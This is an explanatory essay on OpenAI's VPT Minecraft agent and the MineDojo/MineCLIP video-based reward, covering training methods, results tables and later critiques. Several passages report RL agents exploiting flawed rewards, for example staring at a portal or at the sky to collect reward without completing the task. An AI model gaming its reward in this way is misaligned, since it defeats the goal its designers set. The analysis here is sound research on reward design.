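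Even with a reward for each item, the agent could go a long time without earning anything. Human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making an iron pickaxe. The team used a discount factor of 0.999, which reduces the value of a future reward by 0.1% for each frame of delay. A reward 1,000 frames (50 seconds) away counts for about 37% of its value, and one 10,000 frames away for less than 0.005%. Diamonds therefore give almost no incentive to an agent that is still looking for iron, so it has to learn to make the iron pickaxe for the 4 points that the pickaxe itself earns.

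In some places the reward encouraged the wrong behaviour. After making a wooden pickaxe at its crafting table, the agent needs to collect cobblestone and then use a crafting table again to make a stone pickaxe. A sensible player would spend a few seconds breaking the table to take it along, but the quickest way to earn the cobblestone reward is to leave the table and dig straight down. The agent then has enough stone for a pickaxe but nowhere to make it. Unless it has already earned the reward for a stone pickaxe, RL gives it no incentive to climb back up or build another table. The faster it learns to collect cobblestone this way, the less likely it is to discover the next reward. Baker and colleagues call such a reward deceptive. Their best agent eventually learned to return to crafting tables it had placed earlier.

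### How the policy learned from each batch of play

The team trained the agent with an algorithm from *Phasic Policy Gradient* (2020), which uses a policy to choose the actions and a value function to estimate how much reward is still to come. The agent plays for a while, and the algorithm compares the reward it collected with the estimate. If the value function estimated 3 more points and the agent earns 5, the algorithm makes the actions the agent took more likely. If the agent earns 1, the algorithm makes them less likely. A single comparison gives little information about which of thousands of actions mattered, but over many episodes the useful ones accumulate more credit.

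A batch of play reliably shows what the agent would do only while the policy stays close to the one that produced it. The algorithm builds on proximal policy optimization (PPO), which limits how far one batch can move the policy. The limit here is 0.2, so once training has raised an action's probability from 10% to 12%, raising it further brings no benefit. The new algorithm keeps this limit and alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, the policy trains on each piece of play at most once. In the "sleep" phase, the value function trains on the same play up to six times, since repetition harms it less.

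The policy and value function in VPT share almost the whole network, so the sleep phase could change the policy by accident. To prevent this, the algorithm saves a copy of the policy before the phase begins and adds a loss that grows as the current policy departs from it:

L_joint = L_aux + β · KL(π_old, π_θ),

where L_aux is the loss for the value estimates, π_old is the saved copy, π_θ is the current policy and β sets the strength of the restriction. The saved copy is only ever one phase old, so this term does not stop the policy from moving a long way over thousands of iterations.

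Behavioural cloning had trained the agent's policy but not its value function, so its estimates of future reward were useless at the start of RL. The team initially set the weights that produce these estimates to zero, because random values seemed to cause early updates that damaged the policy.

### Keeping skills that have not yet earned a reward

Fine-tuning a network on a new objective can make it lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This matters here because many useful abilities earn no reward at first. For example, the foundation model never smelted iron itself, but it may have learned something about using a furnace from its training videos. Early in RL, the agent earns rewards only for things like logs and planks, which don't depend on that knowledge. Each update still changes the parameters that hold whatever the model knows about furnaces. By the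 time the agent has iron ore and a furnace, it may have lost the ability to use them.

Baker and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty, a technique for which they cite AlphaStar:

L_KL = ρ · KL(π_pt, π_θ).

Here π_pt is a copy of the pretrained policy, π_θ is the policy in training, and ρ sets the weight of the penalty. Unlike the copy in the sleep phase, π_pt stays frozen throughout training. At a given moment in the game, the KL term is the sum over all actions a of π_pt(a) · log(π_pt(a) / π_θ(a)). It is zero when the two policies give every action the same probability, and it becomes large when π_θ gives almost no probability to an action that π_pt sometimes takes.

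Suppose that in a given situation the pretrained policy opens the furnace 5% of the time and does something else the other 95%. If RL lowers the 5% to 2.5%, the KL term is about 0.01. If RL lowers it to 0.01%, the term is about 0.26, or 26 times as large. The agent can therefore change its habits with little penalty, but the penalty is much larger if it abandons one. This helps preserve a skill like smelting, which has to remain possible until the agent can benefit from it.

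The penalty also makes it harder for the agent to play better than the people it copied. The researchers found that a high ρ kept the agent from pursuing the reward properly, while a low ρ failed to protect its skills. They started with ρ = 0.2 and multiplied it by 0.9995 after every iteration, which would have reduced it to about 0.027 by the end of the experiment's roughly 4,000 iterations. The agent therefore stayed close to human behaviour while it learned the early steps and had more freedom later.

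The KL penalty also replaced the entropy bonus, a common RL term that rewards a policy for keeping its choices random, so that an agent that has not found the next reward keeps trying different things. The bonus works well enough when there are few possible actions or when rewards are frequent. It does not help much in Minecraft with a mouse and keyboard, where random key presses almost never produce even a log. With the KL penalty, an agent that has no evidence about which action is better falls back on what people tend to do, which OpenAI said is probably much more helpful than acting at random.

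### Four training runs

The researchers compared four ways of training a player to make a diamond pickaxe. The full experiment ran for about 1.4 million episodes, or roughly 230,000 hours of play.

| Starting policy | What encouraged exploration | Average reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Entropy bonus | Almost none | Occasional sticks |
| Foundation model | KL penalty | About 13 | Iron ore and furnaces |
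| Early-game model | KL penalty | About 25 | Diamond pickaxe, in 2.5% of episodes |
| Early-game model | Neither | At most about 4, going by the items it obtained | Crafting tables |

The agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. It found a few sticks, because breaking leaves sometimes produces one, but this is slow and doesn't lead to later items. Its failure shows how hard the task was with the native human interface, even with a reward for every item.

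The agent that started from the foundation model got much further, learning every step up to mining iron ore and building furnaces. Its average reward levelled off at about 13, just above the 12 points available for wood, stone and iron ore, and the remainder probably came from coal and torches. It did not learn to smelt the ore into ingots. Exploration was still a problem, but at the furnace instead of the first log. Baker and colleagues think the foundation model was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had everything it needed, so RL had no successes to reinforce. Smelting requires a player to open the furnace, put ore and fuel in the correct slots, wait, and take out the result.

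The most successful run started from the early-game model, which the team had fine-tuned on web videos of new worlds. Although that fine-tuning had added no new abilities, RL then took the agent beyond making a furnace. The agent made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20%, and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. It also learned useful skills, such as digging in efficient patterns and exploring caves.

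The agent's average reward of about 25 out of 40 overstates its progress on the final steps. Everything up to the iron pickaxe is worth 24 points, so an agent that always got that far but never found a diamond would score about the same. This agent sometimes failed to make an iron pickaxe, but made up the lost points in episodes where it found diamonds. The diamond pickaxe, worth 8 points and made in 2.5% of episodes, added only about 0.2 to the average.

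The team chose the early-game model after a preliminary comparison with the model fine-tuned on contractors building houses. The house-building model could already make wooden and stone tools, and its reward rose faster at first. The early-game model overtook it only after 800,000 episodes and showed signs of smelting iron by then. Baker and colleagues do not explain the reversal. Perhaps contractors building simple houses had little use for iron, so copying them made the model less likely to smelt it. The comparison used a stronger KL penalty and rewarded items in every tier equally, so the result might have been different under the final settings.

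The fourth run also started from the early-game model but had no KL penalty. It stopped improving after about 100,000 episodes and obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables, all of which the model could already get before RL. The researchers concluded that the agent had probably forgotten later skills, such as making a wooden pickaxe, while improving at the early ones.

The large gap between this run and the one with the KL penalty is good evidence that the penalty mattered, but forgetting may not be the only reason. At the normal learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the network, the agent without the penalty did not even learn to collect logs. The team tried five learning rates and used the best, about a seventh of the normal one. They suspect that the penalty also prevents overly large changes to the policy, especially early on, when the value function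 is still poor. By their description, this run also had no entropy bonus to encourage the agent to keep trying unusual actions. They ran each treatment only once, though the differences between the four are too large to be due to chance alone.

### How the agent compared with people

Baker and colleagues described the agent as "human-level" at making iron pickaxes and mining diamonds, based on how often contractors obtained the same items when trying to make a diamond pickaxe.

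| Item | Agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The agent's figures are for 10-minute episodes, but the contractors had 20 minutes for each attempt. The paper gives no time limit where it reports the contractors' 57%, 15% and 12%, but these figures most likely come from its diagram of the item sequence, which shows the percentage of contractors who got each item within 10 minutes. If so, both sides had the same amount of time, but the contractors had less reason to hurry because they were pacing themselves for a 20-minute game. If the figures instead cover the full 20 minutes, the agent matched the contractors at finding diamonds in half the time.

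Other conditions differed too. According to the notes that Baker and colleagues published with their data, the contractors' time limit excluded time spent in menus, while every frame counted for the agent. They also asked the contractors not to look for villages, whose chests can contain useful items, or for other ways of getting diamonds. The agent had no such instruction. The paper calls the contractors proficient, although the job advertisement said they needed no Minecraft experience. The comparison still has some value, but these differences make it hard to read much into a gap as small as 20% against 15%.

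The gap is much larger at the last step, where contractors made the diamond pickaxe almost five times as often as the agent. About four in five of the contractors' attempts that produced a diamond also produced the pickaxe, compared with about one in eight of the agent's. A likely reason is that the pickaxe takes three diamonds, and an agent that found one or two could run out of time before finding the rest. The claim of human-level play therefore covers the items up to the diamond but not the diamond pickaxe, which the task was named after.

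The comparison with human players also covers only the diamond pickaxe task. The agent had practised this task for well over a million episodes, while the contractors had many other ways to play Minecraft. Neither the reward nor the comparison tested whether the agent could build a house, follow a request or decide for itself what to do. Baker and colleagues describe their RL models as less general than those trained only by behavioural cloning, but better at moving quickly through the technology tree.

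Later work with the released models gives similar numbers. *Interpretability in Action* (2024), which studied the RL-trained agent's internal workings, puts its success rates at about 80% for the iron pickaxe, 20% for diamonds and 2% for the diamond pickaxe. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023), by the organisers of the 2022 MineRL contest, also cites a 20% diamond rate. Both papers may partly be repeating the original figures. Still, the organisers relied on the model enough to make a diamond shovel, which takes only one diamond, the goal of an introductory track. They scored each entry by its best result in 20 episodes, and an agent that finds diamonds in 20% of episodes has a 99% chance of finding at least one in 20 attempts.

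OpenAI's agent found diamonds at about the same rate as the 2021 winner of MineRL's easier track, which relied on hand-written actions. The advance was mainly that OpenAI's agent did everything with a mouse and keyboard.

RL contributed a great deal to the result. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) tested the pretrained VPT model and a fine-tuned version, both without RL training, for 1,000 episodes each, and neither made a wooden pickaxe.

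Finding diamonds has remained difficult for later agents, because players usually cannot see them until they dig nearby. *Optimus-2* (2025), an agent that works through a written list of smaller goals, made an iron pickaxe in 56% of attempts but a diamond pickaxe in 4 of 34. *EviCraft* (2026) tested agents based on language models in episodes of about an hour, six times as long as VPT's. In the harder of its two conditions, lighter models such as DeepSeek v4.1 Flash made an iron pickaxe in 82% to 92% of runs but reached a diamond in 32% to 40%. A stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached one in 72%. We cannot rank these agents against VPT because the rules and time limits differ, but success drops between iron and diamonds in all three projects.

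OpenAI's agent could learn to make a diamond pickaxe only because people who knew Minecraft had listed the items it needed and decided how much each was worth. A new goal, such as building a house or keeping animals in a pen, would need another reward, and many goals have no convenient list of items to count. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that their reward was "handcrafted" and suggest combining VPT with a more general source of rewards, such as MineDojo, which can produce a reward from a description in ordinary language.

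## How MineDojo turned internet video into a reward

VPT's RL stage depended on a hand-made list of rewarded items, but the MineDojo team wanted a reward that needed only a sentence describing the task. In *MineDojo*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a model, MineCLIP, on narrated videos to score how well a short stretch of play matches a description such as "shear a sheep". They then used the score as the reward for training agents by RL. They released the model, a simulator with thousands of tasks, and a large collection of Minecraft videos, wiki pages and forum posts.

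### A simulator with more than 3,000 tasks

The simulator builds on the MineRL code. It uses the same observations and actions for every task, whereas MineRL fitted them to each one, so a single agent can attempt many tasks. It also opens the Nether and the End, the game's two other worlds, and lets researchers choose the terrain, weather, nearby creatures and starting equipment. Besides the screen image, an agent can receive its inventory, health, position and compass heading, and the types of the blocks immediately around it. Crafting takes one action that names a recipe, so this interface is much easier than the mouse and keyboard that VPT's agent used.

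Of the tasks, 1,581 are "programmatic", meaning that code checks the game state to determine whether the agent succeeded. Each has a goal in English and starting conditions, and a few also have a hand-written reward for partial progress. They cover surviving, harvesting, climbing the technology tree and fighting. MineDojo generated them from templates by combining targets, equipment and terrain, so many are variations on the same goal. For example, harvesting wool is easy for an agent that starts with shears next to a sheep, and much harder for one that must make the shears and find the sheep. MineRL's diamond task is one of the 1,581.

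Another 1,560 tasks are "creative" and have no such test, because it is hard to write code that recognises "build a haunted house with zombie inside" or "race by riding a pig". The team wrote 216 of these, extracted 1,042 from YouTube tutorials with the help of human annotators, and generated the other 302 with GPT-3. They also set a distant goal of starting with nothing in a new world and killing the Ender dragon, the game's final boss. This may take a regular player many days.

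GPT-3 also wrote step-by-step advice for some tasks. Its advice for making a gold pickaxe goes from mining iron and gold to collecting ingots without mentioning the furnace needed to smelt the ore. The agents in the experiments did not use this advice.

### How much of the knowledge base the agents used

The knowledge base contains more than 730,000 YouTube videos with 2.2 billion words of English transcripts, 6,735 pages from the Minecraft Wiki, and over 340,000 Reddit posts with 6.6 million comments. The team dropped videos shorter than a minute or with fewer than 100 views, and used an automatic classifier to remove toxic material. For legal reasons they published links to the videos rather than the videos.

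The videos total 33 years, or about 289,000 hours, which is close to the 270,000 hours that VPT's team had before filtering. MineCLIP trained on far less. Fan and colleagues searched the transcripts for the names of Minecraft's creatures, blocks and items, took 640,000 passages that mentioned them, and cut a clip of 8 to 16 seconds around each. Even if every clip lasted 16 seconds, they would total about 2,800 hours, or 1% of the video. VPT's policy trained on about 25 times as much. The experiments did not use the wiki or Reddit text, although the team suggested uses for both, such as teaching a language model to write plans. The results below therefore show what an agent can learn from a small sample of narrated video, but little about the value of the knowledge base as a whole.

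### Matching clips with sentences

MineCLIP matches short video clips with text, extending what CLIP does with images. An image encoder converts each of 16 frames into a list of 512 numbers, and an aggregator combines the 16 lists into one for the whole clip. A text encoder converts a sentence into a list of the same length. Training adjusts the encoders so that a clip's list is similar to the list for the words spoken over it.

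The team built two aggregators. One averages the 16 lists, which is fast but ignores their order, so a clip played backwards gets the same score. The other is a small transformer that can use the order of the frames. The team retrained only the last two layers of CLIP's encoders, together with the new parts.

Fan and colleagues name the training objective, InfoNCE, without writing it out. Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, later retrained the model and give the formula. For a clip with list z_v and its own transcript with list z_t,

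NCE(z_v, z_t) = exp(z_v · z_t / λ) / Σ_z exp(z_v · z / λ).

The sum in the denominator covers the clip's own transcript and the transcripts of the other clips in the batch. The dot product z_v · z measures how well a clip and a text match, and λ, the "temperature", sets how much a difference in match counts. The fraction is the probability that the model picks the right transcript for the clip. Training minimises

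L = −Σ [log NCE(z_v, z_t) + log NCE(z_t, z_v)],

summed over all pairs in the batch, where the second term is the probability of picking the right clip for a transcript.

Suppose a batch has three clips, and one of them shows a player shearing a sheep. After dividing by λ, this clip's match score is 2 with its own transcript, and 1 and 0 with the other two transcripts. The model gives the right transcript a probability of 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72 + 1) = 0.67, for a loss of 0.41. If training raises the score for the right transcript from 2 to 4, its probability rises to 0.94 and the loss falls to 0.07.

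Nobody had to label the clips, since the narrators had already described what was on the screen. But the objective only trains MineCLIP to match words with clips. It doesn't measure whether a player is getting closer to finishing a task, as a reward for RL must.

### From a score to a reward

As the agent plays, MineCLIP compares its latest 16 frames with the goal sentence and with a set of other sentences. If the goal is "shear a sheep", the others might include "milk a cow" and "hunt a sheep". The comparison gives a probability P_G that the goal is the sentence that fits the frames, and the reward is

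r = max(P_G − 1/N, 0),

where N is the number of sentences. With ten sentences, a pure guess would be right a tenth of the time, so a probability of 0.4 earns 0.3 and a probability of 0.08 earns nothing. This small correction turned out to be essential. When the team used P_G itself as the reward, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5% to 0%, and at milking one from 64.5% to 8.6%.

The formula can fail when the target stands still. Fan and colleagues found that an agent looking for a portal could learn to stare at it from a distance, collecting reward at every step without going nearer. For the creative tasks they instead rewarded the change in probability, r_t = P_t − P_(t−1). Ignoring the discount on later rewards, these add up over an episode to the final probability minus the first, so staring earns nothing. On the animal tasks, however, this version almost always failed, with success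 rates of 0% at hunting a cow and 7.6% at milking one. The team therefore had to choose a formula for each group of tasks, which brought back a little of the reward design that MineCLIP was meant to replace.

The agent learned with PPO, which VPT's method also builds on. Because running MineCLIP at every step takes a lot of compute, the team added self-imitation so that the agent would learn more from each episode. They stored successful episodes and those whose total reward was well above average, and every 100,000 steps they trained the policy to copy them. This is behavioural cloning with the agent's own best play as the demonstrations, and the team reports that it made training much more stable and efficient.

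The team also cut the agent's controls to 89 choices, one per step:

- 81 camera movements, combining nine horizontal and nine vertical angles from −60 to 60 degrees in steps of 15. One of them leaves the camera still, which amounts to doing nothing.
- 6 body movements: forward, back, left, right, jump, and forward with a jump.
- 2 actions with the item in hand, "use" and "attack".

Unlike VPT's agent, the MineDojo agent could not craft, open its inventory, or turn and walk in the same step.

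Early in training, the agent's camera and movements jittered, and the video looked so unlike human play that MineCLIP's scores became much less reliable. The team added a penalty for abrupt changes in the distribution over actions from one step to the next. The time spans also differed. MineCLIP's training clips spread 16 frames over 8 to 16 seconds, while 16 consecutive steps at the game's usual 20 a second cover less than one second, in which an agent's walk towards a cow would barely show.

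### Results on 12 tasks

Fan and colleagues tested the method on eight programmatic tasks and four creative ones. They divided these into three groups of four and trained one agent per group, with three training runs and 200 test episodes per run. No task required crafting. The agents started with the animals nearby and the items they needed, such as a bucket for milking, a diamond sword for hunting, or a full set of diamond armour for fighting monsters.

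The team compared MineCLIP's reward with three alternatives. The first was written by hand and used information MineCLIP did not have. For hunting a cow, it gave 200 points for the kill, 5 for each hit, and a small amount for getting closer, using exact distances measured by a laser-like sensor in the simulator. The second rewarded only final success. The third used CLIP without training on Minecraft. The table gives average success rates in percent, with the variation between runs for the two main rewards.

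| Task | MineCLIP | Hand-written reward | Success signal only | Unmodified CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milk cow | 64.5 ± 37.1 | 62.8 ± 40.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt cow | 83.5 ± 7.1 | 48.3 ± 35.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Shear sheep | 12.1 ± 9.1 | 52.3 ± 33.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hunt sheep | 8.1 ± 4.1 | 41.9 ± 33.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Fight spider | 80.5 ± 13.0 | 87.5 ± 4.6 | 47.8 | 0.0 |
| Fight zombie | 47.3 ± 10.6 | 49.8 ± 26.9 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
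| Fight zombie pigman | 1.6 ± 2.3 | 13.6 ± 9.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fight enderman | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 0.3 ± 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Find Nether portal | 37.4 ± 40.8 | none | none | 26.3 |
| Find ocean | 33.4 ± 45.6 | none | none | 9.9 |
| Dig hole | 91.6 ± 5.9 | none | none | 0.0 |
| Lay carpet | 97.6 ± 1.9 | none | none | 0.0 |

MineCLIP helped most on the animal tasks. An agent rewarded only for success almost never milked, sheared or killed an animal, because it first had to find the right one and get close to it by chance. Spiders attack the player, so even that agent often had the chance to kill one. Unmodified CLIP did not help on any of the eight programmatic tasks. The team suggests its scores may have misled the agent because Minecraft's blocky creatures look so unlike real ones.

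MineCLIP did less well against the hand-written reward. It was 35 points better at hunting cows and less than 2 points better at milking them, but worse on the other six tasks, including by 40 points at shearing sheep and 34 at hunting them. The team counts three wins instead of two because the averaging version of MineCLIP reached 72.3% against zombies. That version succeeded at milking in 6.5% of episodes and at the other animal tasks in less than 1%.

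### How far the results support the claims

The paper describes MineCLIP as competitive with hand-written rewards, partly because of a paired t-test comparing their average success rates on each of the eight programmatic tasks. The test gives a p-value of 0.40, and the team concludes that the difference is not significant and that the two rewards are "comparable". But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference, and a test on eight such varied tasks would miss a large one. The success rates average 37% for MineCLIP and 45% for the hand-written reward. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from MineCLIP being 27 points worse to 12 points better, so the data are compatible with a substantial disadvantage.

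The results also varied so much between runs that three runs are too few to rank the rewards. A result of 64.5 ± 37.1 for milking a cow could come from two runs near 90% and one near 12%, if the second figure is a standard deviation. Finding an ocean has an average of 33.4% and a spread of 45.6 points, which suggests that one of the three runs learned the task and the other two did not. Results with the hand-written reward varied just as much on the animal tasks.

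On the programmatic tasks, the agents trained with MineCLIP also received the true success signal from the simulator. Agents trained with that signal alone had near-zero results, which shows that MineCLIP added something important. But the experiment does not show that an agent could learn these tasks from MineCLIP's score alone. This matters because most tasks people might ask for have no success signal.

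The creative tasks test that case because MineCLIP was their only reward. But MineCLIP also graded the results, so an agent that found a way to score well without doing the task could pass. To check the grading, the team had people collect 100 successful and 100 failed episodes of each task and compared MineCLIP's labels with theirs. The F1 score, which combines the share of claimed successes that are real with the share of real successes that are found, was between 97 and 100 for the version that did the grading. This is strong evidence that MineCLIP can tell good attempts from bad ones on these four tasks. It is weaker evidence about agents trained to raise the same score, because training reinforces any behavior that MineCLIP wrongly scores highly.

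The agreement also dropped on harder tasks. In an appendix, Fan and colleagues tested MineCLIP on human-labelled YouTube segments. It had F1 scores of 95.9 for riding a minecart, 91.4 for building a fence, 78.7 for building a farm and 63.7 for building a house. If the test set had equal numbers of successes and failures, a grader that called everything a success would have scored 66.7. Building a house is much more typical of the 1,560 creative tasks than finding an ocean. The team put the ocean and portal tasks in the creative group only because the simulator does not track where oceans and portals are.

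An episode counts as a success if its average MineCLIP score passes a threshold, but the original paper does not give the thresholds. When Jiang and colleagues later trained agents to dig holes, they could therefore only report success rates for a range of possible thresholds.

### New weather, new tasks and one agent for everything

The team then tested the agents in 27 combinations of terrain, weather and lighting that they had not trained in. Success at milking a cow held steady at 64.8%, but fell from 83.5% to 55.9% at hunting a cow, from 80.5% to 62.1% at fighting spiders, and from 47.3% to 39.9% at fighting zombies. For agents that used unmodified CLIP's image encoder, success rates fell further on every task, including from 90.0% to 29.2% at milking. This suggests that training on varied YouTube footage made the agents' vision more robust. However, the agents with unmodified CLIP had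 learned by imitation, which may have made them more fragile.

The agents handled new goals much worse than new scenery. They had never hunted a pig or collected string from a spider, and when asked to, they succeeded in only 1.3% and 1.6% of episodes. They could take any sentence as an instruction, but that did not give them the skill it described. After further RL with about 5% of the original amount of practice, the rates rose to 46.0% and 36.5%. Agents trained from scratch with the same amount of practice reached 0% and 12.5%, so the earlier training had taught something useful about hunting and gathering in general.

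The team also trained a single agent for all 12 tasks by having it copy the earlier agents' successful episodes. It did better than the originals on six tasks, worse on four and about the same on two, and the average success rate rose from 46% to 60%. It sheared sheep successfully 73.5% of the time, compared with 12.1% for the original agent, even though its only examples came from agents that usually failed. The reward probably produced occasional successes, which imitation then made reliable. MineCLIP may therefore be more useful for discovering good behaviour than its success rates as a direct reward suggest.

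### Agents that stare

Other researchers soon found that the reward was weaker than the original results implied. In *Open-World Multi-Task Control Through Goal-Aware Representation Learning and Adaptive Horizon Prediction* (2023), MineDojo's agent succeeded in 0% to 1% of attempts at three tasks in grassy plains, while several agents trained by behavioural cloning succeeded in 18% to 60%.

Jiang and colleagues at Peking University traced the problems to both the data and the training objective. Many clips did not match their transcripts, because narrators talk about other things, automatic captions contain errors and scenes change in the middle of a clip. An agent trained to hunt chickens with the released MineCLIP learned to look at the sky, apparently because doing so gave a high score. Even when clips and transcripts matched, MineCLIP's score mostly reflected whether the target was in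 view, so a distant cow could give nearly as much reward as one within reach of the sword.

They cleaned the data by transcribing the audio again with a better speech recogniser, cutting clips at scene changes, and keeping the pairs that matched best. They then changed the training so that the score would rise as the target grew larger on the screen, a rough sign that the player was getting closer. When the target was small, the program sometimes swapped the clip for a wrong one, with probability

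P_swap = 0.5 × max(1 − s / 0.02, 0),

where s is the share of the picture that the target fills. A cow filling 1% of the picture leads to a swap a quarter of the time, and one filling 2% or more never does. The swaps teach the model to be less confident about distant targets. The researchers called the result CLIP4MC.

*Visual Grounding for Object-Level Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Lu, 2024) extended this idea by altering MineCLIP's image encoder, without retraining it, to show which parts of the picture contain the target. Its "focal reward" is larger when the target fills more of the picture and sits nearer the centre, where a player has to aim. The table gives success rates in percent for hunting four animals.

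| Animal | MineCLIP as released (Jiang and colleagues) | MineCLIP retrained on cleaned data | CLIP4MC | MineCLIP (Jiang and Lu) | Focal reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 11.6 | 17.3 | 39.8 | 3.8 | 71.3 |
| Sheep | 28.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 5.3 | 68.8 |
| Pig | 1.5 | 14.1 | 30.6 | 2.3 | 58.3 |
| Chicken | 0.0 | 15.3 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 29.5 |

Hunting is hard because an animal runs away when hit, and an agent that only watches it will never finish. Cleaning the data alone produced gains that were small compared with the variation between runs, which was 11 to 18 points for cows and sheep. Making the reward depend on distance produced much clearer gains. On milking, shearing and fighting, where the agent doesn't have to chase anything, the released MineCLIP did about as well as CLIP4MC.

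The released MineCLIP model's reward responds to distance, but too weakly to guide an agent from far away. The earlier study, which Jiang co-wrote, measured a correlation of 0.62 between the reward and the size of the cow on the screen, after a logarithmic adjustment. The correlation for CLIP4MC was 0.81. Jiang and Lu's description of MineCLIP's reward as "uncorrelated" with distance is therefore too strong.

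The focal reward depends only on the object named in a sentence, not the action, so it cannot distinguish "milk a cow" from "hunt a cow" without the simulator's success signal. Jiang and Lu acknowledge that this gives up some of MineCLIP's theoretical generality. The reward also needs a target that already exists, which makes it a poor fit for building a house. But their agent learned to follow the highlighted target, and after training on four animals it hunted four others, including llamas and horses, with an average success rate of 48%.

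*VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found MineCLIP weaker still. Agents trained with MineCLIP's reward succeeded 11% of the time at fighting spiders, 31% at milking cows, 20% at shearing sheep and 9% at hunting cows. An agent that received only the success signal reached 84%, 37%, 47% and 15%. When MineCLIP had to pick which of two pictures was closer to the goal, it was right between 39% and 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The picture test may be unfair to a model built for 16-frame clips, and the researchers warn that their results are not comparable with the original ones because they left out self-imitation. That omission does not fully explain the low numbers, because Jiang and colleagues also left it out and reached 82.7% against spiders and 84.1% at milking cows with the same released model.

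In 2022, MineCLIP beat the hand-written reward most clearly at hunting cows, with a success rate of 83.5%. The three later studies that tried it got 11.6%, 3.8% and 9%. They used different controls, starting positions and training settings, so their results do not prove the original figure wrong. But if the reward works only under one team's settings, it is much less useful than one that handles new tasks without adjustment.

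Chen and colleagues replaced MineCLIP with a general-purpose model. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash pairs of pictures from the agent's play, asked it which was closer to the goal, and trained two small reward models on the answers. One scores a single picture. The other estimates whether the agent has made progress over the last 16 steps, which addresses MineCLIP's main weakness because an agent that stands still and stares makes no progress. The combined reward led to success rates of 85%, 95%, 70% and 52% on the same four tasks, each measured over only 15 test episodes.

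Some researchers kept MineCLIP but supplemented it with hand-written rewards, the kind it was supposed to make unnecessary. *RL-GPT* (2024) combines MineCLIP's score with a reward for getting closer to the target, measured by the simulator's distance sensor. For fighting monsters, *Self-supervised Hierarchical Visual Reasoning with World Model* (2026) combines it with the success signal, a reward for each valid attack and a penalty for losing health.

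### What researchers use MineDojo for now

The simulator and the programmatic tasks have lasted better than the reward. *FOUNDER* (2025) tests agents on five of the tasks, including chopping trees and hunting sheep, and reduces the controls further because these tasks involve only harvesting and combat. *You Live More Than Once* (2026) uses harvesting and technology-tree tasks to test agents that write code. Instead of images, the agents receive a text description of the blocks and creatures in view. Results from such different interfaces can't be compared directly, even though they share a benchmark name.

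These studies all use tasks with a coded success test. For tasks without one, newer tools now do the grading that MineCLIP was meant to do. *MineStudio* (2024), a software package for building Minecraft agents, uses general vision-language models to assess recordings of an agent's attempts.

MineDojo's 2022 experiments also did not test the larger aim of a single agent that keeps learning new tasks. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) credits them with partial evidence that skills transfer between tasks, but notes that they did not test whether an agent could combine skills into longer plans or keep adding skills without losing old ones. The 12 tasks were less than half a percent of the suite, and none came from its survival or technology-tree categories.

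MineDojo's videos are harder to use for training a policy because they lack a record of the players' actions. *Learning to Reason in 4D* (2025) instead used MineRL's recordings to train a vision-language model to hunt animals and fight monsters in MineDojo.

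## Four readings of the 2022 results

VPT and MineDojo both combined internet video with RL, and their results fit four accounts of how pretraining and RL relate as routes to general AI. Pretraining may have proved the better route, because RL failed in Minecraft without it. RL may still be the source of mastery, with human video only a starting point. The two routes may have merged, with pretraining supplying the skills and reward supplying the goal. Or little may have changed, because AlphaGo had already imitated people and then improved through RL. The case for pretraining comes largely from the VPT team. The other three rest mostly on researchers' 2025 arguments about AI in general, so applying them to Minecraft takes some interpretation.

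### Pretraining made the task learnable

Baker and colleagues presented VPT as the next step for a method that had already worked with text and images. That method trained models on huge, messy collections of internet data, then adapted them to a task. Researchers usually turned to RL when an agent had to choose a sequence of actions and no labelled recordings existed, but the team wanted to start from pretraining. They expected a fairly simple method to work given enough data, because that had been the pattern with text.

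The main evidence is that an agent trained with RL from random weights never learned to collect logs, while the best pretrained agent, fine-tuned with the same reward, got as far as crafting a diamond pickaxe. The Video PreTraining abstract describes such tasks as "impossible to learn from scratch via reinforcement learning".

The argument was also about cost. Baker and colleagues estimated that paying contractors to record close to 70,000 hours of play would have cost millions of dollars. By their figures, making use of the web footage took only about $2,000 of contractor play, presumably counting just the 100 hours or so that their tests suggested were enough. Training the foundation model then took about nine days on 720 graphics processors. They thought they could collect more than a million hours of Minecraft video, about 14 times what they had used. Supporters of scaling had likewise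 argued that people have already produced the data for language models, and a laboratory mostly has to add computing power.

The team also suggested that predicting people's next actions might be a good way to learn about video in general, even for a task such as describing what happens in a clip. They left this for others to test. To predict whether a player is about to attack, flee or open a chest, a model has to detect the monster, the player's health and the chest, which a good description would also mention. If this is right, VPT's objective is useful for much more than training agents.

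Readers who discussed the release online drew a similar lesson. One wrote that models seemed able to do anything if scaled up, and that the available data determined where this was possible. There was also a prediction that pretrained foundation models for most kinds of data would arrive soon.

However, "impossible" holds only for the conditions the team tested. With simplified controls and a curriculum, OpenAI's 2021 agent learned to obtain 82 items by RL alone, including a few made of diamond. VPT's from-scratch run used the native human interface, one RL algorithm and one way of encouraging exploration. Comparing it with the pretrained runs shows that pretraining made this setup work, which is strong evidence that a human prior helps but weaker evidence that no other method would have worked. The foundation model also needed further training to get past the crafting table.

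### Mastery from trial and error

In its announcement of VPT, OpenAI wrote that RL can bring out high and "potentially even super-human" performance where people can specify a reward. Silver and Sutton (2025) made this idea central to their argument about the whole field of AI in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. David Silver led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton invented many of RL's main techniques.

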